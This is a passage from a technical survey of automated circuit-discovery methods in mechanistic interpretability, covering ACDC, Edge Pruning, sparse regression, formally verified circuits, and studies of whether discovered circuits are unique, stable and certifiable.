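To evaluate the circuits, the researchers measured how probable each system's generated sequences were under the original ProGen3, using the average negative log-likelihood per amino acid (lower is better). The original model's own sequences scored 2.00, those from the full transcoder 2.50, and those from the circuits 2.54. Per-layer transcoders were slightly worse, at 2.57 with all latents and 2.59 for circuits. The researchers converted the difference between 2.00 and 2.54 into a recovery of $e^{2.00 - 2.54} \approx 58\%$.

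For comparison, sequences of random amino acids, with all 20 equally likely, would score at least $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ on average, which is a recovery of up to 37% by the same formula. The circuits are roughly halfway between random sequences and the original model. The circuits also had access to the original activations from each previous step, which prevented errors from building up as the sequence grew.

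The circuits contained 719 latents on average, less than 2% of the total. The standard deviation was 339 and the limit was 1,000, so many searches probably reached the limit before they met the target.

In a second task, the model had to fill a gap inside a protein. The original model, both kinds of transcoder and their circuits all scored between 2.87 and 2.91. The researchers conclude that this small version of ProGen3 is poor at filling gaps. Since the scores are close to the 3.00 of random sequences, the task cannot show which circuits are better.

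They also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations from the probabilities it gives to each protein, without a probe. The rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.29 for the original model, 0.28 for the full transcoder and 0.23 for circuits averaging 256 latents. The search ranked latents by their effect on the KL divergence but used the correlation to decide when to stop. A latent that changes the probabilities of all the mutated proteins by the same amount would rank highly without affecting their order, so some latents in these circuits may contribute nothing to the correlation.

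## Searching by removal, learned masks and formal proof

A ranking scores each unit once, so it cannot account for how the unit's importance depends on the rest of the circuit. A removal search starts with the full model and tests each unit against whatever is left. If two latents can replace each other, removing the first makes the second necessary, so the search keeps it. Other methods train a gate on each unit to choose all the units together, or use statistics instead of experiments on the model. On very small networks, a computer can prove that a circuit matches the model.

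### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known removal search, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs a graph of the model, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is what one node contributes to the input of another. ACDC works as follows:

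1. Start with a circuit $H$ that contains every edge of the full model $M$, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace the edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Remove the edge permanently if $\text{KL}(M \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - \text{KL}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$, where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that edge. Otherwise, restore it.
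4. Stop after testing every edge once.

Each test runs the model on all the prompts, so the compute required grows with the number of edges times the number of prompts. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. A search on the name task took eight minutes on one GPU, with 50 prompts and each whole head treated as a node. Some more detailed searches took several hours.

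ACDC did well on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. All 68 edges it kept were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the name task it kept nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but it missed the heads that suppress the right name. Lowering the threshold added those heads, along with many that Wang and colleagues had not included. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the suppressing heads, because removing one of them increases the logit difference.

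The threshold limits the increase in KL divergence from each removal, but these increases can add up. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, ACDC reduced 1,377 edges to 258 at a threshold of 0.005, and the circuit's KL divergence was 0.33. At a threshold of 0.095, it kept only 34 edges. The divergence rose to 1.2, and the average logit difference was −1.7, so the circuit tended to prefer a wrong variable name. The rule guarantees only that the total divergence stays below $\tau$ times the number of removals, which here is $0.095 \times 1{,}343 \approx 128$.

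For the same reason, ACDC's circuits need not be minimal in any of the four senses defined earlier. A single pass of removals gives a subset-minimal circuit if the criterion is fixed and monotone, but ACDC compares each new circuit with the previous one, so its criterion changes with every removal. It can also keep an edge and later remove everything that feeds it, in which case the edge carries only its corrupted value and has no effect. Conmy and colleagues therefore deleted any edge that did not lie on a path from the input.

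### How the order of removal affects the result

A removal search can return different circuits depending on which unit it tries to remove first, as two of the earlier invented examples show. In the three-latent system, $y = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.4c$, suppose a circuit must score at least 0.7. In the other system, the behaviour occurs if p is active or if q and r are both active.

| System | Order of removal | Circuit |
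|---|---|---|
| Three latents | a, b, c | {b, c} |
| Three latents | b, a, c | {a, c} |
| p, or q and r together | p, q, r | {q, r} |
| p, or q and r together | q, r, p | {p} |

In the three-latent system, the removal order decides which of two interchangeable latents stays in the circuit. In the other system, it also decides the circuit's size, because once the search removes p, it can't remove q or r. All four circuits are subset-minimal, so testing them for unnecessary parts would not show that another order gives a different circuit.

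Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads form an OR gate, and ACDC removed the first head it tried and kept the other. They treat the order as a setting of the algorithm. By default, ACDC tries inputs from later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. When they searched a two-layer model for the circuit that continues repeated sequences, they got better results by trying lower-numbered heads first within each layer. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the result depended partly on numbering that has no effect on the model's computation.

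### Removing latents under a KL limit

On a small model, a researcher can apply the same idea directly to SAE latents, one prompt at a time. The search starts at the embedding layer with every latent in place and removes latents as long as the KL divergence from the original output stays below a limit. It then moves to the next layer. The limit applies to the combined effect of all removals within a layer, so their errors cannot build up unnoticed as they can in ACDC.

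The order still matters, because early removals use up part of the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and removing three latents adds 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the divergence, respectively. A search that removes the first latent has to keep the other two, while a search that starts with the other two keeps only the first.

When the search tests each layer with the original activations restored in the others, the limit applies only to that layer. The combined circuit can then be much less faithful than any layer tested alone, as with the single-layer bottlenecks in ESM2.

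The size of the circuit depends on the value that replaces a removed latent, since a disruptive value can make the search keep a latent it could otherwise remove. One remedy is to look up a training example on which the remaining latents have similar values and use the missing latent's value from that example. This allows smaller circuits, but it changes what a circuit means, because the search can now leave out a latent that the model uses if the other latents predict its value. The lookup is also slow, since it compares each prompt with stored activations from the training data.

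### Edge Pruning

A learned mask gives every unit a gate between 0 and 1 and trains all the gates together. The model's own weights stay frozen. Conmy and colleagues had adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which puts gates on whole heads and MLPs. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on edges instead. The input to node $i$ becomes

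$$\sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier node on the clean prompt, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $z_{ji}$ is the gate. At 1 the edge carries its true value, at 0 its corrupted value, and in between a mixture of the two. Each node now receives its own mixture, so a single running residual stream is no longer enough. The program has to keep a list of all earlier outputs, which takes more memory.

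The goal is to choose the gates that solve

$$\min_{z}\; E\big[\text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_z)\big] \quad \text{with at least a share } c \text{ of the edges removed},$$

where $p_M$ is the full model's output distribution and $p_z$ is the distribution with the gates in place.

The three-latent example shows why training the gates together can succeed where a ranking fails. Suppose each latent is multiplied by its gate, and training minimises

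$$1 - y + \lambda\,(z_a + z_b + z_c).$$

Suppose $z_a$ starts at 0.9 and the other two gates start at 1. Only the larger of a and b affects the output, so lowering $z_a$ doesn't raise the error, and the penalty pushes it to 0. Lowering $z_b$ would raise the error by 0.6 per unit, and lowering $z_c$ would raise it by 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gates on b and c stay open, which gives {b, c}, one of the two smallest circuits at a threshold of 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gate on c closes too, leaving {b}. As with removal, whether the circuit includes a or b depends on the starting point.

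#### Forcing the gates to 0 or 1

In a real model, many gates could settle at intermediate values. Rounding them at the end might then ruin a circuit that worked well during training. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid this by making each gate random during training:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \ln\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range, and $\ln\alpha$ is the value that training adjusts. The second equation stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a gate can be exactly 0 or 1. When $\ln\alpha$ is 0, the gate takes one of these two values in about 5% of draws. When $\ln\alpha$ is −5, the gate is exactly 0 in about 98% of draws.

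A second term in the loss controls the size of the circuit. If $s_{\text{now}}$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is the target, the term is

$$\lambda_1\,(t - s_{\text{now}}) + \lambda_2\,(t - s_{\text{now}})^2.$$

The target rises gradually from 0, and the training procedure adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to enforce it. Bhaskar and colleagues also put a gate on each node, because it was hard to reach very small circuits with edge gates alone. After a fixed number of training steps, they round every gate to 0 or 1, using a cut-off that keeps the intended number of edges.

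The method does not guarantee any of the four grades of minimality. The researcher largely sets the circuit's size through the target, and training searches for a good circuit of that size. Twelve runs from different random starting points produced different circuits of nearly equal size and faithfulness. Two of these circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either.

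#### Edge Pruning against ACDC and gradient scores

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks edges by a gradient estimate. The comparison used the name task with 30 sentence templates and circuits of about 1,100 edges in GPT-2 small:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
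| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A circuit that chose at random between the two names would have a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing at this size. Edge Pruning's running time barely depends on the number of prompts because it takes the same number of training steps regardless. At equal faithfulness, ACDC's circuits had 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's.

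The advantage was much smaller on easier tasks. With only one sentence template, or with "he" and "she" as the only likely answers, the three methods performed similarly except in very small circuits. Gradient estimates have also improved, and in the later benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, averaging gradients over several points matched a learned mask on the name task in GPT-2 small.

Low KL divergence doesn't show that the circuit's edges matter to the model. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore removed each edge once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that was important to the model was also important to the circuit. Some edges mattered a little to the circuit but not at all to the model, probably because the model has backups that the circuit lacks.

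Training gates on a powerful model can also produce a circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of a trained network, which destroyed the behaviour. All the methods then did much worse, as they should, but Subnetwork Probing still partly reproduced the original outputs from the shuffled network, especially when it ablated units to zero. Edge Pruning was not tested this way, and it has many more values to adjust because its gates are on edges instead of nodes.

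#### A 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 3.87 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They searched for one circuit using prompts that contained an instruction, and another using prompts that contained three solved examples.

| Edges kept | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
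|---|---|---|
| Full model (3,872,820) | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit (1,041) | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit (1,464) | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits (653) | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the model's edges, and its accuracy on its own kind of prompt was within three percentage points of the model's, but it gave a different answer from the model in about one case in ten. The 653 shared edges performed well above chance on both kinds of prompt, which suggests that the model partly uses the same mechanism for both.

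Each search took 32 high-end GPUs about 35 hours, and explaining the circuit it found is even harder. In a circuit of more than a thousand edges, the researchers could interpret only a small region. One head there links "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a later head reads the first head's output. The researchers suggest that the two heads compute the result, but they have not tested this.

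### Continuous sparsification

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, use gates without any randomness. Each gate is $\sigma(\beta s_i)$, where training adjusts $s_i$ and the researcher controls $\beta$. The loss is

$$\text{CE}(p_M, p_s) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's output distribution and the circuit's. It differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the gates, so minimising one minimises the other.

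The gates become binary because $\beta$ grows after every pass through the training data. Suppose two gates have $s = 0.1$ and $s = -0.1$. At $\beta = 1$ they are at 0.52 and 0.48, so both units are about half active. At $\beta = 100$ they are at 0.99995 and 0.00005. The sign of $s_i$ then determines whether a unit stays, and rounding the gates to 0 or 1 changes almost nothing. However, a gate near 0 or 1 hardly responds to further training, so the search can lock in a mistake if $\beta$ grows too fast. The penalty $\lambda$ controls the circuit's size only indirectly, so the researcher has to try several values.

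Mondorf and colleagues gated single coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs, which are much finer units than whole heads. Their model had 58 million parameters and performed ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing them. For each operation that changes a single string, they found a circuit with a faithfulness above 0.94. Faithfulness here is 1 minus a scaled distance between the output distributions, so 1 means identical outputs. Unlike the score used earlier, it is not baseline-corrected. They replaced each removed coordinate with its average for the same operation.

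They also compiled four of the operations into transformers whose correct circuits they knew, and the method recovered every neuron. Edge Pruning and ACDC with zero ablation both recovered two compiled programs perfectly. Since most compiled programs lack interactions, these results are weak evidence about real models.

### Sparse regression

ACDC and learned masks require running the model repeatedly with parts of it altered. CircuitLasso, introduced by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead records the model's activations once and looks for statistical relationships in them. It is named after the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

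For SAE latents, it works on two layers at a time. Let $Z_i$ hold the values of all latents at layer $i$ on a set of inputs, and let $Z_j$ hold those at a later layer. The method solves

$$\min_{A}\; \big\| Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k,l} |A_{kl}|.$$

A non-zero $A_{kl}$ means latent $k$ of the earlier layer helps to predict latent $l$ of the later one, and the method draws an edge between them. A separate regression predicts the answer to the task from the last layer's latents. The researcher starts with the latents with the largest coefficients in this regression and traces their edges back through the network.

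The problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution as mask training can. It stops when it is close enough to the best value. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer edges, but the method does not test whether the resulting circuit can produce the behaviour, so it does not guarantee that the circuit is sufficient, let alone minimal.

Yin and colleagues tested a version for ordinary model components on 17 small transformers with known circuits. They counted the edges that each method missed or wrongly added:

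| Method | Average number of wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

The regression was about as accurate as the better gradient method and three times faster. Most of its errors were missing edges. A nonlinear version was slightly more accurate (2.84), but slower than both gradient methods.

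The evidence on larger models concerns choosing latents rather than finding connections. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender revealed the profession. They ranked the latents of one layer, then picked out the gender-related ones by hand and removed them. For Gemma-2 9B, the ranking took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the intervention-based method of Marks and colleagues. Accuracy on balanced data was 81.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Marks method. The two methods were almost equal once the classifier was retrained.

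The method's main weakness is that one latent can predict another without affecting it. Both may respond to the same earlier latent, or to words that often occur together. In GPT-2 small, the method linked a layer-11 latent for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 latent for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to sentences that mention both. They caution against reading the coefficients as causal effects. When they ablated nodes, their circuits scored about as well on faithfulness and completeness as those of Marks and colleagues. Because this test ablated nodes, it supports the choice of latents more than the individual edges.

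Yin and colleagues' regression saves computation compared with learned masks because it never has to run the language model again or compute gradients through it. They argue that learned masks scale badly to SAE latents because each possible edge needs its own gate, but their matrix $A$ also has an entry for each possible edge. With 32,768 latents per layer, that is more than a billion entries for every pair of layers. They did not compare the two methods in experiments.

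### Circuits with a proof

Every method so far tests a circuit on a finite set of inputs, so the circuit could still fail on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues rule this out with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a continuous region.

For an image classifier, the condition is

$$\big| f_M(x)_k - f_C(x)_k \big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x_0.$$

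Here $f_M(x)_k$ is the full model's logit for the right class, $f_C(x)_k$ is the circuit's, and $x_0$ is a real image. "Within $\epsilon$" means no pixel differs by more than $\epsilon$. A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$.

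A second check covers the values given to the units outside the circuit. Here the joined network takes two inputs. The circuit processes the real image, while the full model processes any image from a chosen region and supplies the values for the units outside the circuit. If the proof succeeds, the circuit works with every set of values the model can produce in that region, so the result no longer depends on a choice between zero and mean ablation. The verifier can also run both checks at once.

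The search goes from the last layer to the first and removes a unit whenever the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. This takes one proof per unit.

#### What the guarantee cost

The four networks were small image models. For each one, Hadad and colleagues looked for about 100 circuits, each for a batch of three images. They compared this search with an ordinary one that tested only the images themselves, then used the verifier to check whether the ordinary search's circuits held throughout the region around each image.

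| Task | Units in the network | Ordinary circuit: units | Ordinary circuits that held | Proved circuit: units | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

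The ordinary searches took less than a second. On every task, more than half of their circuits failed, although adding an average of one to three units was enough to get a circuit with a proof.

A circuit fails if its output is too far from the model's on even one point in the region, so a failed circuit may still work on almost all of them. Failure rates also depend on the condition. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the right class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits held on handwritten digits.

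The second check gave similar results. Depending on the task, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held for all the values in the region. Proved circuits were about the same size, but for everyday objects they contained 66 of the 72 filters, and a guarantee explains very little when the circuit is nearly the whole network. When the researchers made the input region for handwritten digits five times wider, the proved circuits also grew, to 29 of 31 neurons, and none of the ordinary circuits held.

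#### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

Hadad and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest circuit of all, provided that the criterion is monotone. It builds up the breaking groups that determine the smallest circuit, starting with single units:

1. Find every single unit whose removal from the full model breaks the behaviour.
2. Compute the smallest set that includes at least one member of each breaking group found so far.
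3. Test that set as a circuit. If it passes, it is the smallest possible circuit, and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, look for breaking groups with one more unit and return to step 2.

In the three-latent example with a threshold of 0.7, the first round finds only {c}, which fails as a circuit. The second round adds the breaking group {a, b}, and the search then returns {a, c} or {b, c}.

If the search stops early, the size of its last set is still a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three in the digit network, so they had at most 4,991 groups of its 31 neurons to consider. Some circuits from the simpler removal search matched the bound, which proved that they were as small as possible. A network with 10,000 units has more than 160 billion groups of three.

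### Choosing a method

Proof is currently realistic only for networks with a few dozen large units, such as filters, and for small regions around particular inputs. It is better suited to checking a safety-critical component than to answering a general question about how a model recognises digits. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult.

For a model the size of GPT-2 small, ACDC is useful when a researcher wants a measured effect for each connection and has only a few hundred prompts. Edge Pruning is better when the prompts vary a lot or the circuit has to be very small. It is also the only one of these methods that has produced a circuit of connections in a model with more than ten billion parameters. Gradient scores take far less compute for a first look, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using them to narrow down the connections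 before training a mask.

SAE or transcoder latents usually have too many possible connections to test or gate individually. A researcher who needs only a set of latents can gate each latent instead. Regression can then suggest connections between the latents, but these connections still need to be tested by intervention. To explain a single prompt in a small model, it is simpler to remove latents while keeping the KL divergence below a limit.

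None of these searches reliably finds backups, so a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to test the circuit's completeness.

The methods also work in sequence. Training a mask doesn't guarantee that every edge it keeps is necessary, but it can leave few enough edges to test individually. Testing every edge of the smaller CodeLlama circuit would take 1,041 trials, while running ACDC on the whole model would take 3.9 million.

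## Whether a search finds one circuit or one of many

A search returns one circuit per run, and researchers tend to call it "the circuit" for the task. This phrase implies that a network performs a given function through one mechanism, or nearly one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Benchmarks rely on the same assumption when they score a search by how closely its circuit matches a single known answer.

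Testing the assumption means asking whether several different circuits pass the same test, whether the same search returns the same circuit on new data, and whether circuits that look different carry out the same computation. These questions can have different answers. In the three-latent example, $y = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.4c$, both {a, c} and {b, c} pass at a threshold of 0.7. A search that always tries removing a first returns {b, c} every time, so its result is stable even though it isn't unique.

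### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list every circuit. One network computed XOR and had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran each of its subnetworks alone, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that made no mistakes, which they called perfect circuits.

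They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, which means choosing a cut-off that divides each neuron's activations into 0 and 1. Sometimes more than one cut-off works. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1, the neuron is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.3 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.7. On average, each perfect circuit had 536 consistent interpretations.

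Starting from the algorithm didn't give a single answer either. The researchers took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that represented each formula's intermediate steps, even when values from other inputs were swapped in. Both formulas fitted the same network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

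These counts overstate the disagreement. The 85 perfect circuits need not be minimal, so some may be smaller circuits with a useless neuron added. XOR is also a weak test because it has only four input combinations. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, which is expected because several circuits can tie for smallest.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

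Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for alternatives in a real language model. Their search trains a gate on every edge, as Edge Pruning does, but an edge outside the circuit carries zero instead of its value on a corrupted prompt. The training loss favours a circuit that does the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, $R$, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

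$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{e \in R} g_e.$$

Here $N$ is the number of edges in the model, $g_e$ measures how far the gate on edge $e$ is open, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, and both always ranked the right name higher. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. This overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, the circuits in each pair overlapped by 5% to 11% and scored at least 91%. The overlap in nodes was much higher, so the circuits in each pair mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently.

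#### The edges that every circuit contains

The researchers also ran the search 20 times on each task. For the name task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But the number of edges common to every run cannot rise as runs are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges are also enough on their own for the model to choose the right name more than 90% of the time.

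Three of those edges are enough for 86.7%. They form a chain from the embeddings to the first MLP, then to one attention head (10.7), and then to the output. When the researchers banned all three, the search no longer found a circuit with accuracy above 80% for the whole task. It did find good circuits without those edges when the researchers divided the prompts by the order of the names and searched each group separately.

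They also argue that none of the three edges is necessary on its own, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge from a chain should block it as completely as removing two.

The three-edge circuit may solve the task by a shortcut that exists only when everything else is set to zero. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 is one of the heads that suppress names. In this circuit, the head receives no input that would determine where it attends, so it presumably gives every token equal weight. It would then suppress the repeated name about twice as much as the other one, because that name occurs twice. The intact GPT-2 instead uses several groups of heads to detect the repetition and direct attention away from the repeated name.

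#### Why there are so many

More circuits pass a lenient test than a strict one. With Edge Pruning on the name task, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, but by only 6% when they just had to produce the right answer.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also make a counting argument. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, and that the test cannot distinguish nearly equal outputs. If there are more circuits than distinguishable results, some circuits must give the same result. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits of 1,000 edges, but a test that sorts the output on each of 900 prompts into 100 levels has only $10^{1800}$ possible results.

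This makes it likely that many circuits behave alike, but it doesn't show that any of them behaves like the full model. The theorem assumes that resemblance separately, by requiring the circuits' logits to stay close to the full model's. It also assumes that edges contribute additively, which the interactions described earlier contradict.

### How much the circuit depends on the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how stable a search is when its data change. They first measured the exact indirect effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean for these exact effects, and often larger than the mean for gradient estimates of them.

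Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a search also has to set a cutoff for which edges to keep, and a small error can change the circuit by moving an edge across that cutoff.

To see how much the final circuit varies, they repeated gradient-based searches on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing the data in three ways. They bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing a new dataset of the same size with replacement. They also generated new prompts and paraphrased the old ones.

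| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 share 72 edges.

Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so the search runs on less varied prompts. The paraphrasing figures also exclude subject-verb agreement, so the rows of the table don't cover the same tasks.

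The last column limits what we can conclude from the instability. Circuits that disagree with the model on 44% of prompts are poor explanations, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether several good circuits exist. In one comparison on the name task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with Llama on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. More data or better estimates might reduce instability, but several circuits could still pass the test even with unlimited data. They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that overlap counts every edge equally, so it could be low even when the only edges that vary are ones that matter little.

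### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searching into a guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record how often each unit or edge is in the circuit.
4. Include a component if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$ with high statistical confidence, and exclude it if its exclusion rate is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

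The guarantee is easiest to understand for replacements. Suppose somebody replaces $r$ examples in the dataset. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all of them and sees exactly the same data as before. The replacements can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives

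$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

The same formula covers added and deleted examples. For image models, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which protects against one edit because the inclusion rate afterwards is still at least $0.95 - 0.4 = 0.55$.

This example also shows that the guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit stays unchanged. The proof shows only that the majority decision stays the same. If the inclusion rate falls from 0.96 to 0.56, the method would abstain when run on the edited data, and the component would drop out of the circuit.

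For GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 edits because the researchers deleted 95% or 99% of the examples in each run. They describe training sets of 100 prompts, so at a deletion rate of 99%, a search has one prompt on average, and in over a third of runs it has none. The guarantee at that rate therefore applies to a vote among searches that had almost no data.

The certificate also doesn't establish whether a circuit is unique or faithful. In the three-latent example, {b, c} would receive the certificate if the search always tried to remove latent a first, although {a, c} is just as good.

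#### Results outside the original data

The researchers searched ResNet-101, an image classifier, for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, and tested the circuits on other image collections. Each circuit was a set of channels, and they set all other channels to zero.

| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |
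| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, containing 27% to 42% of the channels, compared with 40% to 70% for the ordinary ones. In the circuit for digital watches, the method abstained mostly on channels that responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch.

Anani and colleagues measured these accuracies only on images of each circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. The test shows that the circuits favour their class, but not that they can distinguish it from others. A circuit that is right on 94% of images when the full model is right on 7% also describes the model's behaviour on those images poorly.

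The language results avoid the first problem because the right answer varies from prompt to prompt. On the name task, certified and ordinary circuits both scored 100%, but the certified one needed only 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit scored 100% with 49% of the edges, and the ordinary one scored 99% with 80%.

### Different edges, same computation?

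Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target word.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of the Pythia models, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed them. For each condition they ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

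The circuits seem at first to be specialised by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). Circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones.

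To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the ones found in only one. If the added edges were specialised for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. But the gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as in the condition the edges came from. Between 87% and 93% of these edges also appeared in only one of the three runs for that condition. They seem to be interchangeable ways of completing the circuit.

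In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly shared edges and the full circuits.

#### How the level of evaluation changes the verdict

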